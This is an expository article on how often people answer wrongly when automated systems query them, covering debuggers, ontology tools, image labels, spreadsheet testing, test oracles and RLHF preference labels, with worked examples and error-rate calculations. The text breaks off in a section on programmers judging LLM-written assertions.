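# Errors in people's answers to automated systems: how common they are, why testing methods assume them away, and what follows for AI oversight

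## What systems ask people, and what counts as a wrong answer

Many computer methods rely on people to answer questions. A program determines what information it needs, shows someone a question, and then treats the reply as fact. Software debuggers work this way, as do the tools companies use to label data for machine learning and much of the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. People sometimes answer wrongly, and the damage depends on how often they do so, which questions they get wrong, and how the method uses their replies.

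Algorithmic debugging finds a bug by asking the programmer whether intermediate results are correct. Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, explain it with a small sorting program that returns [3,1] when given [1,3]. The debugger first asks whether sorting [1,3] should give [3,1], and the programmer says no. The programmer then says that sorting [3] should give [3], that inserting 1 into [3] should not give [3,1], and that inserting 1 into an empty list should give [1]. Each "yes" rules out a step, and everything that step called, as the source of the bug, while each "no" narrows the search to that step and the ones beneath it. After these four answers, the debugger can point to the faulty line, which has "greater than or equal" in place of "less than or equal", without the programmer having to look at the code.

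Image labelling looks simpler. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) recounts how the makers of ImageNet, a large photograph collection used to test image recognition, searched the web for pictures of a given class and then asked people whether each picture showed it. One photograph of a suspension bridge was labelled a pier. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues corrected this and other plain mistakes when they relabelled 50,000 ImageNet images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026).

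AI developers ask people a vaguer question, such as which of two replies is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a dataset in which four people judge each pair of replies. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply covers factors to consider in 356 words, and the other answers in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. The judges disagreed about which reply was better.

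### Queries, oracles and errors

A query is a question that a system selects and asks a person so that it can use the answer. In *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?*, Rodler, Jannach and colleagues (2019) study debuggers for ontologies, which are descriptions of a subject area written in formal logic. They count a question as a query only if every answer that a full expert might give would rule out at least one candidate explanation of the fault. A wrong answer can therefore lead the search away from the true fault.

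An oracle is whatever a method consults for the correct answer. It is usually a person, but it can also be a language model or an older version of a program. For example, *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a debugger of the kind Shapiro introduced in 1982, with a language model as the oracle instead of the programmer.

An oracle error is an answer that differs from the correct one. Under the formal definition that Rodler and colleagues give, an oracle always sorts statements correctly into those that the intended ontology implies and those that it does not, so the term is strictly a contradiction. They still report "oracle errors" because in practice a fallible person does the oracle's job. Software testers use "oracle" more loosely, which suits people better. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner calls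 the always-correct oracle a myth and instead treats an oracle as a tool that helps a tester decide.

The decision can go wrong in two ways. A false pass is when someone judges a faulty item correct (Kaner calls this a "miss"), and a false alarm is when they judge a correct item faulty. A tester who checks only the number will give a false pass to a program that adds 2 and 2 and gets 4 but takes ten hours. A tester will raise a false alarm if a printer misses its one-minute deadline because another computer has just sent it a long document.

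In the sorting example, suppose the programmer had carelessly said yes to the third question. That false pass would have ruled out the step that contains the bug. Only the general sorting rule would have remained, and the debugger would have reported it as the bug even though it is correct.

Comparisons such as the one about the necklace fit this vocabulary badly. Both replies may be acceptable, so a person can err only by choosing the worse one, which is possible only if one of them is worse.

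### Replies that only look like errors

Some questions have no correct answer as worded. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked a benchmark that asks whether particular objects appear in 500 photographs. Its answers come from human labels in an older dataset, and some were wrong, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. Others depended on definitions that nobody had set, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear or an airport vehicle as a car. Neuhaus and Hein marked these "ambiguous" and dropped them from the corrected benchmark. Volkov and colleagues had the same problem with toy guns. They changed the question by adding a tag for toys, drawings and other imitations, so that annotators no longer had to decide individually how to treat them.

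The form of a question can also make a correct answer look incomplete. The original ImageNet annotators had to confirm or reject a single proposed label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) contrasts this with asking them to classify the image by picking out every label that applies. An annotator who confirms that a picture of a cluttered desk shows a computer mouse is correct, even if the picture also shows a keyboard and a telephone.

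Differences of value are harder to separate from error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people asked repeatedly whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One always says yes and the other always says no. Each applies a consistent standard, so it would be odd to call either mistaken. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reserves "annotation error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as a misread instruction or a misclick, and calls legitimate disagreement "human label variation". The distinction matters a good deal for comparisons of AI outputs, because Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements there to taste, length or an underspecified request.

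One practical way to tell an error from a different reading is to have people review their own answers. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and wrote down a reason for each label. Two months later, the same four judged the pooled labels and reasons under blind conditions. A label that its own annotator now rejects is a good candidate for an error, while one that the annotator still defends against the others suggests a different reading of the sentence. The test can miss errors that come from a settled misconception, because the person will defend those too.

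"I don't know" is another kind of reply, and a method can handle it sensibly only if the form allows it. Insa and Silva mention that a debugger can accept it and ask about another step. Rodler and colleagues allow for an oracle that cannot classify some statements. In the label audit reported in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the annotator could mark a label correct, wrong or unclear. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose between two short video clips, but also let them call the clips equally good or say they could not compare them. The system recorded equally good clips as a half-and-half preference and left pairs that people could not compare out of the data. Without such options, an uncertain person has to guess. When there are two possible answers, a blind guess is wrong half the time, and the record does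 not show which replies were guesses.

### Random and systematic error

Genuine errors differ in whether asking again helps. Chew and colleagues write the error in an answer as a sum of three parts:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$, which affects everyone; $\rho_i$ is the lasting tendency of person $i$, such as a lack of medical knowledge; and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is whatever went wrong on occasion $t$, such as tiredness or a distraction.

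A random error varies between people or occasions, so repeated answers can cancel it. Chew and colleagues give an example of a momentary error, in which an annotator correctly accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it on a second pass. A second opinion would probably expose the slip. If three people each independently have a 10% chance of such an error, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

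A systematic error is one that most people make on the same kind of question. Volkov and colleagues found an ImageNet photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper that shows a sidewinder, a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from the viper. They confirmed the correction by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Asking more non-experts would not have helped, because a majority vote makes this kind of error more likely. If 80% of people get a question wrong, a majority vote among three of them is wrong about 90% of the time.

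For the same reason, the agreement rate, which is how often two answers to the same question match, is a poor measure of accuracy by itself. Two people who both call the sidewinder a viper agree, whether or not that answer is counted as correct.

A lasting personal weakness falls between these cases, because asking the same person again will not reveal it but asking different people may. Papers therefore draw the line in different places. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) counts an annotator's stable biases as systematic and keeps "random" for momentary lapses, while *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) focuses on whether a source of variation has a structure that a model could learn. For someone deciding whether to pay for more answers, the useful test is whether the errors would cancel across the people available.

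### What an error rate is a rate of

Reports often give an error rate, such as "5% errors", without stating the denominator. The rate depends heavily on that choice, as an invented example shows. Ten people check 100 program outputs each, and 100 of the 1,000 outputs are faulty. The checkers pass 30 of the faulty outputs and flag 20 of the correct ones as faulty, and every checker makes at least one mistake.

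| Denominator | Errors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | 50 wrong answers | 5% |
| The 910 verdicts of "correct" | 30 false passes | 3.3% |
| The 100 faulty outputs | 30 false passes | 30% |
| The 10 people | 10 who erred at least once | 100% |

All four rates describe the same afternoon's work. The rate per "correct" verdict helps in judging whether an approved output is safe to use, while the rate per faulty item measures how well the checkers catch faults.

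The error rate per verdict also depends on how many outputs are faulty, even if the checkers' performance stays the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs had been faulty, and the same people had missed 30% of those and raised false alarms at the same rate as before, about 0.3% of their "correct" verdicts would have been wrong, a tenth of the earlier rate.

Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of the benchmark's "yes" answers were wrong, against 1.7% of its "no" answers, a gap that a single average would have hidden. The 1.7% itself depends on how the benchmark's designers chose which supposedly absent objects to ask about. When they picked objects at random, 0.3% of the "no" answers were wrong. When they picked the objects most common in the dataset, which are more likely to be in the background, 2.6% were wrong. Another 13.8% of the "yes" answers were ambiguous. The error rate for "yes" answers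 rises from 9.3% to 10.8% if these cases are left out of the denominator, and to 23.1% if they are counted as errors.

The most serious misreading is to take the share of people who make mistakes as the share of answers that are wrong. In the main user study by Rodler and colleagues, about a quarter of the participants made at least one mistake, but each participant gave many answers, so the share of wrong answers could be far lower.

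### How small rates add up

A method that asks a series of questions needs the whole series to be right. If each answer is wrong with probability 5%, independently of the others, then the chance that 12 answers contain at least one error is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

or 46%. Twelve is a realistic number: participants who used the query-based debugger in the study by Rodler and colleagues answered 11.6 queries on average before they finished. At 1% per answer the chance is still 11%, and at 10% it is 72%. To keep 95% of such sessions free of error, people would have to answer wrongly less than once in 230 questions.

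This calculation depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that one person in twenty gets every answer wrong and the rest make no errors. The average is still 5% per answer, but only 5% of sessions contain an error, and those sessions are worthless. If errors were spread so evenly that no session had more than one, 60% of sessions would contain an error. The same average rate per answer is therefore compatible with a wide range of rates per session, and a builder who needs the rate per session does better to measure it directly.

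### Preference labels, reward models and RLHF

AI developers use people's answers in bulk and indirectly. A preference label is a person's choice of the better of two AI outputs, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels to train a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train the language model to follow instructions. Next they collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Finally, the developers train the language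 model to produce outputs that score well. The reward model replaces human judges in this step because people could not rate everything the system produces in training. Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots and game-playing programs with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. Where developers use RLHF, an error that many people share can enter the scores, and the reward model will then apply it to outputs that no person has judged.

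## Why testing and debugging methods assume error-free answers

Most methods that use people's answers rely on the perfect-oracle assumption, which is that every answer is correct. Some designers state this assumption openly, while others build it into a definition or an experiment, where readers can easily overlook it. The assumption makes strong guarantees possible, but it leads designers to leave out the questions that would reveal a mistake.

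### Where the assumption comes from

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues), a survey of 694 publications. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Weyuker named and questioned the "oracle assumption", the belief that a tester can routinely tell whether a program's output is correct. Researchers were putting most of their effort into choosing test inputs, as if checking the output were easy. Weyuker described programs for which the assumption fails, such as those written because nobody knows the answer and those that produce more output than anyone can check. A tester may also misunderstand what a program should do, and so compare its output with the wrong specification.

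In the same year, Shapiro's *Algorithmic Program Diagnosis* (1982) presented a debugging method that depends on an oracle at every step. Shapiro's Yale thesis, which MIT Press published as *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983), develops the method at length. Maeji and Kanamori (1988), in *Top-down Zooming Diagnosis of Logic Programs*, pointed out that this method and two related ones, by Lloyd and Pereira, all assume a device "which always answers correctly". Maeji and Kanamori knew that the device would often be a programmer, so they concluded that the questions should be easy and designed an algorithm that keeps questions about the same procedure together.

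Other researchers treated the premise as a temporary simplification. Francel and Rugaber, in the undated *Fault Localization Using Execution Traces*, list "All information provided by the oracle is accurate" among their working assumptions. They wanted to focus on locating faults and planned to drop the requirement that the oracle be consistent.

In ontology debugging, the assumption is part of the definition of an oracle, which Rodler and colleagues write as a function $ans$ that sorts each statement $ax$ into $P$ (implied) or $N$ (not implied), such that

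$$ans(ax) = P \Rightarrow \mathcal{O}^* \cup \mathcal{B} \models ax \qquad\qquad ans(ax) = N \Rightarrow \mathcal{O}^* \cup \mathcal{B} \not\models ax$$

Here $\mathcal{O}^*$ is the intended ontology, $\mathcal{B}$ is a set of statements already accepted as correct, and $\models$ means "logically implies". The function may leave some statements unsorted, so the definition allows for ignorance but not for error. *Interactive ontology debugging* (Shchekotykhin, Friedrich and colleagues, 2011) also assumes that the intended ontology stays the same throughout a session, which rules out a person changing their mind halfway.

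### What correct answers guarantee

Assuming error-free answers lets designers guarantee that a debugger will find a bug. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) sets out this guarantee for Shapiro's method. The debugger records a faulty computation as a tree, with each step above the steps it called. A step is buggy if its result is wrong but every result directly beneath it is right. Any tree with a wrong result at the top must contain a buggy step. If every result directly beneath the top step is right, the top step is buggy. Otherwise, the debugger moves down to a wrong result and asks about the results beneath that one. Because the tree is finite, the search must end at a buggy step.

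The debugger can ask about any step, rather than descending one level at a time, and prune the tree after each answer. If the answers are true, each smaller tree still has a wrong result at the top and so still contains a buggy step. Francel and Rugaber credit Shapiro with showing that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of procedure calls. If every answer halved the tree, a computation with 1,000 calls would take about ten questions and one with a million calls about twenty.

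Every answer shrinks the tree, whether it is right or wrong, so the debugger always finishes normally and reports a single step. But that step is guaranteed to be buggy only if the answers are true. Suppose there is only one buggy step. A wrong "yes" can rule it out, as in the sorting example. A wrong "no" sends the search beneath a correct result, where the bug can lie only if a later step happened to cancel its effect.

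Rodler and colleagues describe the same kind of conditional guarantee for query-based ontology debuggers, which can be sure of identifying the true fault if users always answer correctly. If users make even a few errors, the debugger is not guaranteed to come close to the fault.

Programmers have built the same assumption into their tools. Caballero and colleagues compared 14 algorithmic debuggers and found, to their surprise, that most offer no way to undo an answer, so a user who notices a mistake has to restart the session. Freja, a debugger for the programming language Haskell, also accepts "maybe yes" and "maybe no". It provisionally treats them as yes and no, and can revisit them if the search doesn't find the bug. This helps users who know they are unsure, but not those who are confidently wrong. Some debuggers also store answers for later sessions, which reduces the number of questions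 but means that a mistaken answer can affect those sessions too.

### A hidden premise of testing research

Testing researchers have often relied on the assumption without mentioning it. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, argue that the theory of testing left oracles out of account. This made it straightforward to prove results about test methods, but the results could mislead people working on real projects. Staats and colleagues therefore added oracles to the theory and defined what a perfect one would be. An oracle is perfect for a program $p$ and specification $s$ if, for every test $t$,

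$$o(t,p) \iff corr_t(t,p,s)$$

The left side means that the oracle passes the program on that test, and the right side means that the program does what the specification requires. An oracle is "sound" if the left side implies the right, so that it never gives a false pass. It is "complete" if the right side implies the left, so that it never raises a false alarm. Staats and colleagues consider sound oracles rare in practice, because many check only some of a program's outputs. Oracles can also be incomplete, for example when one expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, although users need no greater accuracy.

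A small example from the same paper demonstrates how much the choice of oracle matters. A program runs in rounds. In each round it should output the number that the user entered in the round before, but a fault doubles the number when the program stores it. Inputs are whole numbers from −49 to 50. One test plan runs all 100 possible one-round tests, and the other runs a single two-round test, chosen at random. The chance of detecting the fault depends on the plan and on what the oracle can see:

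| Test plan | Oracle sees only the output | Oracle also sees the stored number |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 one-round tests | 0% | 100% |
| One random two-round test | 99% | 99.99% |

The doubled number reaches the output only in the second round, so one-round tests cannot reveal the fault to an oracle that sees only the output. With that oracle, the two-round test misses the fault only if the first input is 0, because doubling 0 changes nothing. If the oracle can also see the stored number, every one-round test with a nonzero input reveals the fault. Changing only what the oracle can see therefore reverses the ranking of the two plans.

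The oracles in this example differ only in what they see, but the example can be extended to include carelessness. If a person who can see the stored number overlooks the fault in 30% of the tests that reveal it, independently each time, the single two-round test catches the fault only about 70% of the time, while the 100 one-round tests still almost certainly catch it. On a program without faults, the single test does better. If the same person raises a false alarm on 2% of correct results, 100 tests will produce at least one false alarm in 87% of cases, compared with 2% for a single test. A study that assumes a perfect oracle cannot reveal either effect.

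The omission has also made published studies hard to compare. Staats and colleagues point to two influential experiments on whether testers can safely remove tests from a large collection. The experiments reached conflicting conclusions, and the papers reporting them leave important details of the setup implicit, including the oracle, so readers cannot tell whether different oracles explain the conflict.

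### Which reasons justify the assumption

The most defensible reason for assuming error-free answers is that a theorem about a debugger must start from some premise about the answers, and "all of them are correct" is the simplest. If the theorem holds, any wrong diagnosis must also come from the answers or the debugger's implementation, not from the search algorithm. This justifies using the premise in a theorem, but it gives no reason to believe that any particular user's answers are all correct. A designer could instead assume that at most one answer in a session is wrong and look for a method that still finds the fault, presumably with more questions.

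A weaker reason is that researchers usually compare debuggers by simulation. They take a correct ontology or program, insert a fault, and have software answer the queries by consulting the correct version. This works well for measuring how many questions a debugger needs or how quickly it selects them. Shchekotykhin and colleagues compared a strategy that tries to halve the number of suspects with one that also uses estimates of where faults are likely. The second did almost 60% better in some cases, and it found the fault in an ontology of more than 33,000 axioms with an average of five queries. They also tested how well it performed with good, average and bad estimates, but they did not vary the quality of the answers.

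A simulation like this cannot support the assumption that people answer without error, because the experimenter supplies the correct answers. Rodler and colleagues say more generally that computational studies cannot establish whether the assumptions behind a debugging method hold.

Finding out whether people answer without errors requires user studies. A simulation needs only a collection of faulty ontologies, but a user study also needs people who can read them, and few can. Rodler and colleagues review three earlier studies of ontology debugging, with 12, 14 and 14 participants. Everyone in the smallest study had at least nine months' experience with ontologies and took a 30-minute training session, but there were too few participants for statistically significant results. The assumption that people answer without errors went unexamined for so long because such studies are hard to run.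 When Rodler and colleagues ran larger ones, participants made mistakes.

The effort of getting answers from people also influenced which problems researchers chose to work on. Barr and colleagues accept that a person is the final source of answers when no automatic oracle is adequate, and they call the resulting difficulty the "human oracle cost problem". Asking people fewer questions is the obvious way to reduce that effort, but it can make matters worse if their answers are sometimes wrong.

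The last reason is that users know what they want. A programmer who asks for a sorting function knows what "sorted" means, and no higher authority can overrule them. Barr and colleagues allow for this view when they remark that, philosophically, one could regard human oracles as correct, with correctness a matter of subjective human judgement. This view justifies letting the user decide what the program is for. But most queries require the user to judge whether one particular result fits that purpose, and a person who knows the purpose can still misjudge the result. Caballero and colleagues mention a debugger that, while searching for a fault in a compiler (a program that translates code), put a question of more than 1,400 lines to its user. Even a user who knows what a compiler should do could overlook something in a question that long.

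Shchekotykhin and colleagues come close to acknowledging that users can answer queries incorrectly. They cite psychological studies in which people made systematic errors when writing or interpreting logical statements, and they use knowledge of such errors to estimate which axioms are likely to be faulty. Users also have to interpret logical statements to answer the queries, so they presumably make similar errors in their answers.

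### Four axioms and one wrong answer

An example that Shchekotykhin and colleagues and later Rodler and colleagues use to explain query-based debugging also serves to show how it goes wrong. An ontology contains four axioms:

1. Every A is a B.
2. Every B is a C.
3. Every C is a D.
4. Every D is an R.

It also records that an individual, w, is an A. Rodler and colleagues suggest reading A as maths students, B as students and C as university members. Here, D stands for library-card holders, R for employees, and w for a maths student called John. The four axioms together imply that John is an employee, but he must not be. Removing any one of them would block that conclusion, so the debugger has to treat all four as possibly faulty.

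It separates them by asking what else must be true of John. Each suspect fits a different set of answers:

| Faulty axiom | Must John be a B (student)? | Must John be a C (member)? | Must John be a D (card holder)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose axiom 4 is the faulty one, since many people with library cards are not employees. The debugger asks whether John must be a card holder. The correct answer is yes, and it would identify the fault immediately, because if John holds a card and cannot be an employee, axiom 4 must be removed.

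The person answers no, perhaps thinking of students who never collect their cards. Axioms 1 to 3 together imply that John holds a card, so the debugger concludes that one of them is faulty and rules out axiom 4. It then asks whether John must be a university member, and the person correctly says yes. This clears axioms 1 and 2, because if John is a member, axiom 3 alone implies that he holds a card, which contradicts the first answer. The debugger therefore reports that axiom 3, "every university member holds a library card", is faulty, although that axiom is correct.

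No contradiction appears. A careful person would give the same two answers if axiom 3 really were faulty, so the record can't be used to tell the two cases apart. If the user deletes axiom 3, the ontology will satisfy every recorded requirement: John is a member, he does not have to be a card holder, and he is not an employee. But axiom 4 remains and will classify the next card holder added as an employee. The user might still notice that axiom 3 looks fine, but someone who has just denied that John needs a library card is unlikely to object when the debugger points to the rule that gives him one.

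Changing the order of the questions does not help. A debugger that tries to halve the number of suspect axioms would ask about membership first, get the answer "yes", and keep axioms 3 and 4 as suspects. The same wrong answer about the card would then lead it to axiom 3 again. Asking whether John is a student would not reveal the mistake, because the expected answer is "yes" whichever of the two axioms is at fault. Of the questions in the table, only the one about the card could expose the mistake, if the debugger asked it again.

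The debugger will not repeat the question, because a query must by definition eliminate at least one suspect whatever the answer, and getting the same answer again would eliminate none. The same rule excludes any other question whose answer is already predictable. Such questions would waste the time of someone who never errs, but they are the only ones that can produce an unexpected answer from someone who does.

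Suppose axiom 4 is still faulty, but the debugger asks about membership first and the person wrongly says that John need not be a university member. Only axioms 1 and 2 remain, and both predict that John need not be a card holder. The expected answer to a question about the card, "no", would eliminate neither axiom, so the question does not count as a query and the debugger doesn't ask it. If it did, the person would say "yes". No row of the table has a "no" for membership followed by a "yes" for the card, so the answers would show that either the ontology contains more than one fault or an answer was wrong. Instead, the debugger asks whether John is a student, gets a "yes", and wrongly reports axiom 2.

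The same problem arises with any question about a single statement. A "no" eliminates the suspects whose removal would leave an ontology that implies the statement. A "yes" cannot eliminate any of those, because adding a statement that an ontology already implies changes nothing. The two answers therefore never eliminate the same suspect. By definition, each answer must eliminate at least one suspect, so the opposite answer must leave that suspect in place. A contradiction would require an answer that eliminates every suspect, which can never happen. However many mistakes the person makes, the debugger will always have a suspect left to report.

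Efficient questioning thus removes the redundancy that would expose an error. Questions that bundle several statements are a partial exception, because a person who sorts "John is a member" and "John is a card holder" on the same screen could give the combination that fits no row of the table, which would reveal a mistake. Otherwise a designer has to add redundancy by asking extra questions, or stop treating answers as final. A Bayesian debugger, for instance, would lower the probability of axiom 4 after the wrong answer but not rule it out.

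Ordinary test collections contain redundancy by accident, since many tests run much the same code. *First, Debug the Test Oracle* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) uses this redundancy to find wrong verdicts. In its experiments on a standard set of faulty programs, wrong verdicts badly impaired algorithms that locate faults automatically. The researchers flagged tests whose verdicts differed from those of other tests covering similar lines of code. On average, more than 75% of the flagged verdicts were wrong, and the fault-locating algorithms performed much better once the verdicts had been corrected. The method depends on neighbouring tests having mostly correct verdicts. If a tester misjudges a whole group of similar tests in the same way, the method won't flag them, because their verdicts agree.

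## Error rates when people check programs

Reported error rates for people checking programs range from 1–2% to more than 50%. The studies' tasks and denominators differ widely, so someone building another system can make little use of a study's rate without knowing what people were judging and what the researchers divided by.

### Looking up the answer in a description

The lowest error rates come from ontology debugging. Rodler and colleagues gave computer science students an ontology with planted faults, a debugger, and a plain-language description of what a correct ontology would express. The ontology covered either a university or an IT domain. In principle, the students could answer any question by reading the description closely.

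The 29 students in the first study wrote their own test cases instead of answering queries. A test case is a statement that the correct ontology must imply (positive) or must not imply (negative), and the debugger used these to shorten a list of more than 150 possible explanations. Of the 174 positive test cases, 18 (10%) were faulty, as were 17 of the 70 negative ones (24%), for an overall rate of 35 in 244 (14%). Each student wrote about eight test cases. If errors had occurred independently at the overall rate, only about 27% of the students would have written no faulty test cases. Ten of the 29 students (34%) identified all five planted faults.

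In the second study, 23 students made mistakes equally often when answering queries and when writing test cases, even though writing a test case gives a person more chances to go wrong. The writer has to think of a useful statement and put it into formal logic, as well as decide whether it is true. Each student debugged one of two ontologies by answering queries (11.6 on average) and the other by writing test cases (13.1 on average).

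Rodler and colleagues give no rate per answer for this study, but the share of students who made at least one mistake, about a quarter, implies one. If every answer is wrong with the same probability $p$, independently of the rest, then for students who give $n$ answers each

$$1-(1-p)^n = 0.25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.75^{1/n}$$

The quarter may refer to one session (about 12 answers), which makes $p$ 2.4%, or to both (about 25 answers), which makes it 1.1%.

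Other results from the same study support the higher figure. All 23 students who used the query-based debugger answered queries until only one explanation remained, and 6 of them ended up with the wrong one. If the debugger worked as designed, correct answers always lead to the right explanation, so each of those six must have answered at least one query wrongly. That is 26% of the query sessions alone, which gives a rate of 2.6% per query.

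The assumption that errors are independent affects the estimated error rate. If the six students made only one mistake each, the rate is about 2.2%, the lowest that fits the outcomes. If each of them misunderstood some piece of notation and got four queries wrong as a result, the same number of sessions would fail but the rate would be 9%. Rodler and colleagues say that the large majority of inputs were correct, which rules out a rate much higher than that.

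Even so, the error rate seems to have fallen about fivefold between the two studies, although the second used harder ontologies, with more than 1,000 possible explanations at the start. Queries cannot explain the improvement, because students who wrote test cases in the second study did no worse than those who answered queries. The researchers had rewritten ambiguous passages in the descriptions, the students had more training in ontologies, and the researchers thought they had motivated them better to work carefully. Nobody varied these factors separately, so we can't tell which helped most.

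### Marking values in a spreadsheet

Spreadsheet users write formulas without thinking of themselves as programmers, and they usually have no description to check each value against. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers*, Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel (2005) asked 20 students with no programming experience to test and repair two spreadsheets. The students had up to 20 minutes for a gradebook adapted from a real instructor's and up to 30 for a larger payroll sheet. Each spreadsheet contained five faults taken from mistakes other spreadsheet users had made. The students could put a checkmark on any value they believed correct and an X on any they believed wrong, and the software then shaded the cells most likely to contain the faulty formula.

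In the gradebook, 8.99% of the checkmarks and 5.95% of the X-marks were mistaken. In the payroll sheet, the shares were 20.62% and 3.33%.

It would be easy to read the payroll figures as meaning that users overlook a fifth of wrong values. But they are shares of verdicts: of the values that users passed, a fifth were wrong. How many of the wrong values users overlooked depends on how many checkmarks they placed for each X-mark, as a calculation from the payroll percentages shows:

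| Checkmarks for each X-mark | Share of marked wrong values that users passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 9 | 66% |

In the last row, about 186 of the 900 checkmarks would be on wrong values, as would about 97 of the 100 X-marks. The published percentages are the same in all three rows. These percentages exclude cells that users left unmarked, where they may have missed other wrong values.

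For the same reason, the difference between the two sheets may have little to do with how carefully people worked. Payroll had harder faults, and its cells depended on one another in more complicated ways, so a single bad formula can put wrong values into many other cells. With more wrong values in the sheet, an equally skilled user would place more of their checkmarks on wrong values.

Ruthruff and colleagues add that mistakes made up "just under 25% of the tests" and affected 74% of debugging sessions, which start with an X-mark and end when the user edits a formula. The 25% cannot be a share of all the marks, because none of the four percentages above exceeds 20.62%. It presumably covers only some of them, such as the marks users made during those sessions. The 74% matters more to anyone who builds a tool on such marks. In the gradebook sessions that contained a mistake, a technique that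 counted passed and failed tests rated correct cells as slightly more suspicious, on average, than faulty ones.

Other experiments with spreadsheet users gave similar results. In *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, Ko and colleagues (2011) report that 5% to 23% of judgements were wrong across three studies, including *Garbage in, garbage out?* by Phalgune and colleagues (2005). In all three, people were much more likely to pass a wrong value than to reject a correct one.

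### Vetting tests and checks that software has written

Tools can now write tests and checks for a program, leaving people to decide which to keep. A typical test generator runs the program and records whatever it does as the expected behaviour. If the program has a bug, the buggy output becomes the expected value, and the test keeps passing until somebody notices that the value is wrong.

In *Classifying Generated White-Box Tests*, Honfi and Micskei (2019) asked 54 graduate students to sort generated tests into those that encoded a fault and those that described correct behaviour. The median misclassification rate was 33% for the tests that encoded a fault and 25% for the correct ones. After a replication brought the total to 106 students, the median rate was 20%. The 33% is a rate among only the tests that encoded a fault, and the spreadsheet study has no equivalent figure. Because people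 misclassify some of these tests, experiments that credit a test generator with every fault its tests encode count some that a real user would miss.

People do no better with invariants. An invariant is a condition that should hold whenever the program reaches a certain point, for example that a counter is never negative. Tools infer invariants from a limited number of runs, so some of those they propose held in those runs by chance and are false in general. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) had 30 people separate the correct invariants from the incorrect ones. According to *OASIs Oracle Assessment and Improvement Tool*, developers on average rejected between 9.1% and 31.7% of the correct invariants and accepted between 26.1% and 58.6% of the incorrect ones, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

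OASIs is a tool for finding flaws in assertions, which are lines of code that raise an alarm if a condition fails. A flawed assertion can raise a false alarm on correct code or give a false pass to faulty code. For example, if a function subtracts y from x, an assertion that the result must differ from x will raise a false alarm whenever y is 0. If a function is meant to return the larger of two numbers, an assertion that requires only that the result be at least as large as both will give a false pass to a faulty version that returns 1 for the inputs −1 and −110.

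Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*, asked 39 people which of these two flaws, if either, an assertion had. They were right 29% of the time. A random guess among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so the participants were getting very little from reading the code. The question is hard because a person has to imagine runs of the program they haven't been shown, including runs of buggy versions.

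People often fail to repair an assertion fully even when they are told what kind of flaw it has. In a second experiment, Jahangirova and colleagues gave 29 other participants this information and asked them to fix each assertion. Those who worked by hand produced fully correct assertions 21% of the time and partly correct ones 43% of the time. The rest used OASIs, a tool that generates a test case exposing the flaw, and their rates were 33% for fully correct assertions and 67% for partly correct ones.

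People also seem to make frequent errors when they check formal specifications, which state in logic how a system must behave. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, had 62 people judge whether sets of logical constraints would keep a simulated agent safe and let it complete its task. On average, 45% of their judgements were right.

### Assertions from a language model

Some researchers have proposed that programmers who use AI to write code should review short assertions about what the code does instead of the code itself. This depends on people being able to tell good assertions from bad ones. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers.

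Participants in an online survey saw a series of short functions, each with a description of its purpose and one postcondition, which is an assertion about the function's result. They had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the postcondition described its behaviour correctly. The study used 26 functions from HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, with one correct and one incorrect postcondition for each. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the postconditions for an earlier project. The researchers removed any that were trivial, very long or syntactically broken, so most of the remaining mistakes were plausible.

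In this experiment, a postcondition is incorrect if it rejects at least one correct result. A programmer who approves an incorrect postcondition therefore adds a check that will raise false alarms about good code. Participants separately rated completeness, which is whether a postcondition is strong enough to catch bugs.

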